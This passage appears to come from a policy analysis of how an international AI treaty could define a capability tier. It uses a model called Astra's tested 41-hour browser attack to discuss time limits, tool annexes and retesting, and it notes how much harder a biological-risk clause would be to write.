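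The time limit wouldn't cause a dispute here. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours, including the time to adapt it to the public release. But if the negotiators had set the limit at 40 hours, the attack might not have counted.

The clause also depends heavily on the tools in Annex A. OpenAI describes Astra as able to attack many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". If the Technical Body added a better tool, an older model could immediately enter the tier without any change to its weights. The treaty would have to specify whether the model's developer must retest it. It could give developers time to retest, as the OPCW did for facilities already working with newly listed chemicals.

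The repairs in the table would remove most of the disputes about Astra, but not the one over the 10 percent estimate. To remove that one, the parties could require a report after an event an inspector can verify, such as the model's first successful attack on any system on the Reference List.

A biological clause would be harder to write this way. Testers can attack a browser again the next day, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks and still left wide uncertainty. A panel with 30 days to decide would not have time for a new trial and would have to rely on written tests and expert judgment. The clause would therefore need to specify which test scores put a model in the tier until better evidence arrived.
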